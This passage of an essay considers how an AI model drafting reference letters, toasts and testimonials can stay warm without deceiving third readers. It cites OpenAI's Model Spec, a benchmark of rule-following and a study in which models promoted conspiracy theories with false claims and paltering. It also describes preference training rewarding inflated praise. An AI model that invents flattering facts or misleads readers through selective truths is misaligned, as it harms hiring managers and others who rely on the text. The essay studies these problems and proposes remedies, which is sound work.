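| 12th | 10th | 4th |

Readers could correct the first error by subtracting two places. The second error is like the crowded convention, because the averages are so close that ordinary variation between letters would hide the differences. Judging by the essay marks and the West Virginia letters, the second error seems to deserve more attention than it gets.

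Half of the readers could first study ten practice letters from the same writer, along with the analysts' true ranks. Accurate estimates afterwards would support the argument that expected exaggeration deceives nobody, while continued errors about particular analysts would count against that argument.

A smaller trial could give the model one fact about each analyst, such as Dana's migration, and ask for a full-page letter. Researchers would record whether the model wrote a short letter, invented details to fill the page or asked for more information.

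A drawback of imaginary records is that no manager has worked with the analysts, so nobody has a private opinion to exaggerate. Researchers could partly fix this by asking real managers to rate former colleagues confidentially before requesting letters about them. They could then compare each letter with the rating given by the manager who signed it.

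## What a model should do when asked for praise

Managers like Lee need letters now, so developers have to decide what their models should write before researchers have run these experiments. Some developers have published rules for their models' behaviour. OpenAI's rules cover lying and persuasion in detail, but other developers may not use the same ones.

### What OpenAI's rules permit

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and gives each rule a level of authority. Users can't change the highest rules, which mostly forbid help with serious harm. The rule against lying has "user" authority, so a user can override it, but only with an explicit instruction. Users can override weaker rules, called guidelines, implicitly. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has also allowed it to swear.

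By default, the model should not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties", which partly protects the hiring manager who reads Dana's letter. But OpenAI defines a lie of omission as deliberately withholding information that would materially change *the user's* understanding of the truth. Lee already knows about Dana's written warning, so leaving it out of the letter doesn't change what Lee understands.

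The model may also argue one side of a question if a user asks it to. In two of OpenAI's examples, the user requests praise of someone who is or could be a real person. In the first, the user wants a persuasive speech on why a candidate is the best choice in an election, and the model should write it as long as the speech doesn't target a particular group of voters. In the second, the user wants an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The model should write this too, but OpenAI's sample answer mentions that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths, so the argument is one-sided without hiding the most important fact against him.

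The rules seem to have different implications for three things that Lee might type:

| Lee's instruction | Does it override the rule against misleading people? | What the model should write |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a glowing letter." | No, because it asks for warmth and not for falsehoods | A letter as favourable as the facts allow |
| "Don't mention the warning." | It may not need to, because Lee knows about the warning | A letter without the warning |
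| "Say she has never had a warning." | Yes, explicitly | The false sentence, unless a higher rule forbids it |

OpenAI also tells the model to consider the likely preferences of third parties when it interprets an instruction, which is another reason not to treat "glowing" as permission to deceive the hiring manager. If the model is unsure of a detail that the reply doesn't need, it should leave it out. For example, if Lee has mentioned only the migration, the model shouldn't add that Dana mentored two junior colleagues.

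### Whose expectation of truth counts

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics. The model should supply them, because it isn't lying if the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". People who read satire don't expect its statistics to be true either, so this reasoning holds whether we consider the user or the reader.

Suppose Lee asks a model to write a reference letter for Dana and to make up a story about how she calmed an angry client. Lee won't be deceived, because he knows the story is invented. But the hiring manager will expect it to be true, and Lee can't waive that expectation on the manager's behalf.

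OpenAI partly addresses this by warning that using a model's output to mislead others may break its separate Usage Policies, and it can act against the accounts of people who do so. Policing misuse separately has some merit, because a conversation often doesn't show where a text will be used. But OpenAI can only punish misuse it finds out about, and the hiring manager may never discover that the story was false. If Lee has pasted Dana's record into the conversation, the model also has better evidence about this letter than anyone is likely to have later.

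The rule would close this gap if it let users waive the expectation of truth only for texts whose intended readers wouldn't expect them to be true either. The model could still write satire, fiction and absurd references used to train personnel staff, but it couldn't falsely write that Dana has never had a warning.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had revised its rules to follow five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This applies most directly to what the model tells Lee. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms,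 so it gives the model more reason to consider the hiring manager.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the spec with an older one and found them similar in practice. Users can still explicitly override rules that have user authority. If the rule against misleading third parties still has that authority, Lee can waive it on the hiring manager's behalf.

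The revision may do more to help Lee himself. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and wants its own model to consider how a user might respond to consequences he has overlooked. Its example is someone who would later regret sending an angry email. Lee might also regret leaving the warning out of the letter if the new employer learned about it and asked him why. The model should point this out but let Lee decide, because OpenAI doesn't want it to treat a guess about what he would eventually choose as his decision.

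### Published rules and actual behaviour

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow their developers' rules. It used documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the only three found to be detailed enough. The documents take different approaches. Mowshowitz, for example, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. A model trained on character presumably has to rely more on its own judgment in a case like Dana's.

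The researchers had GPT-4.1 generate situations that would test each rule and write prompts for them. They kept 20 prompts per rule and collected replies from 16 models. Three of those models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then judged whether each reply complied. They also judged their own replies, because the researchers mainly wanted to know whether a developer's model follows the developer's rules by that model's own judgment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 74% of the time (79% elsewhere in the paper), and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64% of the time. GPT-4o, an older model, followed OpenAI's rules more closely than GPT-4.1 did.

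These models are now old, and the researchers chose prompts that ranged from poor tests of a rule to demanding ones, so the figures don't show how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use. The averages also combine honesty with matters of style. One of OpenAI's rules at the time called for refusals of about one sentence, and the Claude models did badly on it because they explained themselves at length. By October 2025, OpenAI preferred its models to explain refusals briefly and offer other help, so failing to follow a published rule is not always bad behaviour.

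Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a model follows its rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the 2026 rules. Even with a perfect rule about reference letters, a developer would have to test whether its models followed it.

### Three policies

If a developer could make its model follow any policy, it could have the model write whatever users ask for, favour the subject while sticking to the facts, or insist on balance.

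Writing whatever users ask for respects their freedom to decide what to say about other people. Lee has worked with Dana and will sign the letter, while the model has only one message and perhaps a file to go on. Letting a few companies decide how warmly millions of people may recommend each other is also uncomfortable. OpenAI takes this concern seriously, and tells its model not to act as an enforcer of morality and never to refuse a request unless its rules require it.

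Needless refusals would also harm people who have done nothing wrong. A hospital manager who writes poorly in English may have excellent nurses, but they would get weaker letters than the nurses of a manager who writes well. A model that refused to help the first manager because references can be abused would make this unfairness worse. Refusing also does little to stop a determined liar, who can type "she has never missed a deadline" without help.

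These are strong arguments for helping with references and against asking suspicious questions, but they don't justify false or invented claims. An honest manager loses nothing when a model refuses to write a false sentence. He also doesn't want an invented story, so supplying one doesn't respect his freedom.

The case for insisting on balance is stronger than it may seem. The hiring manager often has nobody else to ask, and the applicants who lose to Dana have no say in her letter. If one widely used model mentioned everybody's weaknesses, readers could compare candidates more fairly, and no referee would have to worry that rival candidates' letters hid their weaknesses. A manager who felt uncomfortable criticising a colleague in a letter could also truthfully say that the model always includes a weakness.

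A balanced letter can still be inaccurate. Dana's warning concerned a single lapse, and a letter that gave it as much space as the migration would exaggerate its importance. The model also has no information about whether the lapse was serious, whether company policy lets Lee disclose it, or what the other applicants' letters contain. As long as other referees write generous letters, a balanced one may make a candidate look much worse than she is. Some forms of praise, such as wedding toasts, aren't expected to be balanced at all.

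Favouring the subject within the facts seems to be the best default. It has two conditions:

1. Every factual claim in the text comes from the record or from the person who asked for it.
2. The text as a whole doesn't give its reader a false belief about anything important to her decision.

Lee gets a warm letter that the hiring manager can rely on. The first condition is much like the rule a barrister follows when drafting a witness statement. The second is harder to apply because the model has to know who will read the text and why, but without it the model could mislead the hiring manager using only true sentences.

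A staff appraisal needs more balance than this, because the company wants an assessment and the employee can respond to it. The model can write almost any praise a speaker wants for a wedding, because the guests aren't using the speech to make a decision. The policy also lets the model fulfil only part of a request. If Lee insists on "she has never missed a deadline", the model can write the rest of the letter without that sentence.

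### One paragraph about Dana, three ways

Lee has given the model Dana's whole record and said that the job is in regulatory reporting. An inflated paragraph might read:

> Dana is the best analyst I have ever managed. She has never missed a deadline, and her documentation is impeccable. She transformed our reporting system almost single-handedly while mentoring two junior colleagues. Any regulatory team would be lucky to have her.

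Each of the first three sentences contains something that the record contradicts or doesn't support.

A balanced paragraph could use the same record:

> Dana ranked fourth of the twelve analysts on my team. She led a migration that cut the time to produce a report from three days to one. She finished 41 of her 50 projects on time. She also received a written warning for missing documentation and has not repeated the lapse.

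This is accurate and would suit an appraisal, but it seems cold as a reference. A reader used to enthusiastic letters may think Lee is trying to warn her about Dana.

A favourable but accurate paragraph leaves room for what only Lee knows:

> Dana is one of the stronger analysts on my team of twelve. She led our move to a new reporting system, which cut the time to produce a report from three days to one. [Lee: what did you see her do that made this work?] This letter covers her technical work, and I would be glad to answer questions about the rest of her record.

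The model should put a short note to Lee above this draft:

> I left out Dana's written warning. The employer would probably want to know about it, because this job involves regulatory reporting. You could add: "She once received a warning for missing documentation and has not repeated the lapse."

The model could instead put the warning in the draft and tell Lee that he can remove it. That would protect the hiring manager better if Lee sent the letter without reading it. But the letter might then disclose something Lee never decided to disclose, and Dana couldn't undo that. The last sentence of the favourable draft is a compromise that keeps the letter from implying a clean record and invites the hiring manager to ask.

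Some readers will miss that hint, so the compromise works best if the lapse happened long ago. If it happened last spring, the model should recommend the extra sentence more firmly. If Lee still says no, the model can keep the letter to Dana's technical work, but it shouldn't call her "meticulous" or "ideal for regulatory reporting", because the warning is evidence against both.

Lee may also sincerely think that Dana is the best analyst he has managed, despite the ranking. The model can ask whether he thinks she is better than the three analysts ranked above her. If he says yes and explains that the ranking covered only one unusual year, "the best analyst I have managed" is his honest opinion, and the model can write it.

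### Other kinds of request

The three policies give different results for other texts:

| Request | Write whatever the user asks | Favour the subject within the facts | Insist on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding toast | Any praise and any story | Free exaggeration, but real stories | Praise and the groom's faults |
| Award nomination | Any achievement | The nominee's best work, with credit to colleagues | The case for and against her |
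| Reference that Dana drafts for Lee to sign | Lee's opinions, as Dana imagines them | Facts, with gaps for Lee's opinions | The same, with Dana's weaknesses |
| Testimonial by an invented customer | The testimonial | A message asking real customers for comments | A mixed review, equally false |

A model writing a best man's toast can call the groom "the kindest man alive" without asking for evidence. But if it makes up a story about the groom driving through a storm to help a stranded friend, the best man may assume it came from his notes, and the guests will believe it. The model should ask for a real story or label its own as an example. An obviously absurd story, such as one in which the groom wrestles a bear, needs no label.

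An award nomination can leave out Dana's late projects, because the judges know that her nominator is arguing for her. The greater risk is giving her credit for other people's work. If Lee nominates her for the migration, the model should ask who else worked on it. "Dana led a team of four" is still impressive, and it is fairer to the other three, who might deserve the award as much and will probably never see the nomination. The model should also be careful with claims such as "the first analyst in the company to do this", which sound good but which Lee may never have checked.

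A self-drafted reference is often legitimate, even though it looks like a forgery. Lee may have asked Dana for a draft that he intends to rewrite. Dana can supply the facts about the migration, but she can't know how Lee compares her with other analysts, so the model should leave a gap where his judgment belongs. It could also put "Draft by Dana for Lee to revise" at the top. With this approach, the model doesn't need to find out who is typing, because if Lee is the user, he can fill in the gaps himself.

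OpenAI tells its model never to question users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse, and that seems right here. The model can still ask questions that improve the letter, such as "How would you compare her with others you have managed?" Asking "Are you really her manager?" insults honest users and doesn't stop dishonest ones. But if Dana says that Lee will never see the letter, the model should refuse to write it in his name. In a similar example, OpenAI's model declines to help a user copy a doctor's signature but offers to help with the delayed insurance claim that led to the request.

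A review from an invented customer is the easiest case. Suppose Dana becomes a freelancer and asks for a review by "Sarah, a delighted client", who doesn't exist. The model can't favour Dana while staying within the facts, because there are no facts about Sarah's experience. Making the review more balanced wouldn't help. A fake customer who found Dana "excellent but a little slow to reply" might even be more convincing than one with no complaints. The user can't authorise the review either, because OpenAI places obedience to the law above users' wishes, and US rules forbid fake testimonials.

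The model can still help Dana get real testimonials. It could write a short message to her past clients, with two or three questions that make it easy to reply. If she only needs filler text to see how a web page looks, it can write "Sample testimonial: replace before publishing", which can't deceive a buyer.

### Working practices

A model can follow this policy mostly by changing how it drafts, and the most useful change is to ask for evidence. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband. OpenAI prefers the model to ask about memories and qualities that matter to the user instead of immediately writing that the husband's love is "a guiding light". Similarly, for a reference, the model could ask Lee what job Dana wants, what he has seen her do well, and how she compares with others in the same role.

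Three questions are probably enough, because a busy manager won't answer ten. OpenAI suggests that the model ask for missing information and start writing at the same time, so it could give Lee a short draft based on the migration and explain what would make the draft stronger.

The model should prefer specific facts to adjectives, and name the comparison group whenever it compares Dana with other people. A hiring manager who reads "a top-tier analyst" has to guess who the others are, so the model should write something like "one of the stronger analysts on my team of twelve". Counts need totals for the same reason, as in "41 of 50 projects". If the comparison comes from one year's ranking, the letter should give the year.

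When a fact is missing, it is better for the model to mark the gap than to invent something plausible. This conflicts slightly with another of OpenAI's guidelines, which favours text that someone can use immediately over a partial draft. That guideline makes sense for an email about a meeting, but a gap in a reference is useful because Lee has to read at least that part of the letter before sending it. If he sends it without reading it, the hiring manager will see "[Lee: what did you see her do?]", which is embarrassing but won't mislead anyone.

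However, filling the gaps in forty letters would be a real burden. If Lee has no time to add anything, the model should write a shorter letter without gaps and tell him that more detail would help Dana. An agent that will send the letter itself shouldn't leave gaps either. It should show Lee the finished text and get his approval first, since he can't take back an email.

The note about what the letter leaves out should be brief and come before the draft, where Lee is more likely to see it. It should name the problem and suggest a fix. "Please check this letter for accuracy" does neither, and Lee will soon ignore it if it appears every time. The model should give the note once and accept Lee's answer, unless he asks for a sentence that the note contradicts.

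Lee may bring his own draft and ask the model only to correct the grammar. OpenAI gives an example in which a user asks for a small change to a program that contains a mistake. The model makes the change, leaves the mistake alone and points it out. It could do the same if Lee's letter says that Dana never misses deadlines. It would correct the grammar without quietly changing the claim, and tell him that the record shows nine late projects. If Lee has read this and still wants the claim made more persuasive, the model should decline to improve that sentence.

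Some products make these notes impossible. A company might build a personnel system that sends a model an employee's details and inserts whatever comes back into a letter. OpenAI tells its model to return exactly the requested format in such systems, so the model has nowhere to put a comment to Lee. In that case, the model should leave out anything it can't support. The company could improve the system by adding a separate field for notes, or by showing Lee which sentences came from the record, which from him, and which from neither.

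### Telling the model to be accurate

A developer or an employer could also instruct the model to use only accurate claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested such an instruction in a very different setting in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after.

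Only one of the experiments, with 818 participants, included the accuracy instruction, which told GPT-4o to use accurate and truthful arguments and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion. The table compares this experiment with an earlier one that used the same model without the instruction.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when the model argued for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
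| Fall in belief when the model argued against it | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| Clearly false claims when the model argued for it | 22.8% | 5.9% |

The instruction greatly weakened the case for conspiracy theories and had little effect on the case against them. Part of the reason is that in about 15% of the conversations where the model had been asked to promote a theory, it didn't, often because it began with accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier persuasive effect.

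Costello and colleagues think that much of what remained was paltering, where the model chooses suggestive facts and leaves out their context. This is the finding that applies most directly to references. An instruction to be accurate should remove a false claim such as "she has never missed a deadline", but it would still allow a true but misleading one such as "she has delivered 41 projects on time". The instruction therefore needs a second part, such as "Do not leave the reader with a false impression of anything that matters to this job."

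The effect probably wouldn't be the same size for reference letters. About 91% of the participants' conspiracy theories were false, so the facts were usually against the model. Most of the facts about Dana are in her favour, so an accurate letter could still persuade the hiring manager to appoint her. The instruction should weaken letters for poor candidates much more than letters for good ones, as an employer would want, but no one has tested this.

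GPT-4o's training data also included a lot about the moon landing and other popular subjects of conspiracy theories. The model has no information about Dana except what Lee provides, so an instruction to be accurate can't help it recognise a false claim that Lee makes about her. The instruction can help keep the model from inventing details, as the earlier study of rewritten résumés found. Lee is also unlikely to add the instruction himself if he wants an inflated letter, so the developer or his employer would have to do it.

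In the experiments, Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims afterwards, and participants who had heard the case for a theory ended up believing it less than they had before. A hiring manager who reads Dana's letter gets no such correction and probably won't learn what the model left out until Dana has started the job.

The last of the four experiments shows that a model's behavior depends a lot on its developer. The researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence, much as Lee might. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 88% to 97% of conversations, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 tried in only 21%, and fewer than 4% of its claims were false. It was stricter than the override in OpenAI's rule on lying would suggest. It may have followed other rules about harm, so we can't assume it would be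 equally strict about a reference.

### Rating drafts from the reader's side

Training could make a model accurate without anyone having to ask. Preference training rewards inflation when only the person who wants the praise rates the drafts. An obvious remedy is to have the reader rate them too, but not just by picking the letter they like best, because readers don't know which one is true. In Costello and colleagues' first two experiments, participants rated the arguments of the model promoting conspiracy theories as stronger than those of the model debunking them, although the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments favours debunking.

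It would be better to measure what readers come to believe. Raters could read a letter about one of twelve imaginary analysts and estimate where she ranks, without seeing her record. The developer knows her true rank and could lower the reward for each place by which the estimate is wrong:

reward = user's rating − penalty × places between the estimate and the true rank

In the earlier example, users' preferences gave the inflated draft a reward advantage of 0.5, and training raised the share of inflated drafts from 30% to 76%. Suppose the inflated draft makes readers think Dana ranks first, which is three places too high, while the accurate draft leads them to Dana's correct rank.

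| Penalty per place | Reward advantage of the inflated draft | Inflated drafts after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 49% |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 8% |

In this example, a penalty of 0.3 is enough to reverse the effect, even though users still prefer the inflated draft. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a developer can do this without ignoring what users want. The model would still learn to write warm, readable letters, because users reward them and such letters needn't mislead anyone about rank.

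The penalty also discourages letters that undersell Dana. If the model calls her "good" and readers take this to mean she ranks ninth, the same rule lowers the reward. The model would probably learn to state comparison groups, because "fourth of twelve" leads readers to the right estimate more reliably than any adjective.

This method can favour false letters if readers discount what they read. Suppose readers assume that every referee exaggerates by two places. If a letter truthfully ranked Dana fourth, they would guess that she was sixth. If it falsely ranked her second, they would correctly guess fourth, so the false letter would earn the higher reward. The developer therefore needs a separate penalty for claims that contradict the record, even when those claims lead readers to the right conclusion.

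A rank also doesn't capture everything that matters to an employer. Two analysts could both deserve fourth place, one with excellent documentation and the other with a recent warning. Raters should read the letter with a particular job in mind, then see the full record and say whether the record contains anything they would have wanted to know. Their answers would teach the model which omissions matter, if the raters understand the job. Someone who has never worked in regulatory reporting might not see why missing documentation is worse there than a few late projects.
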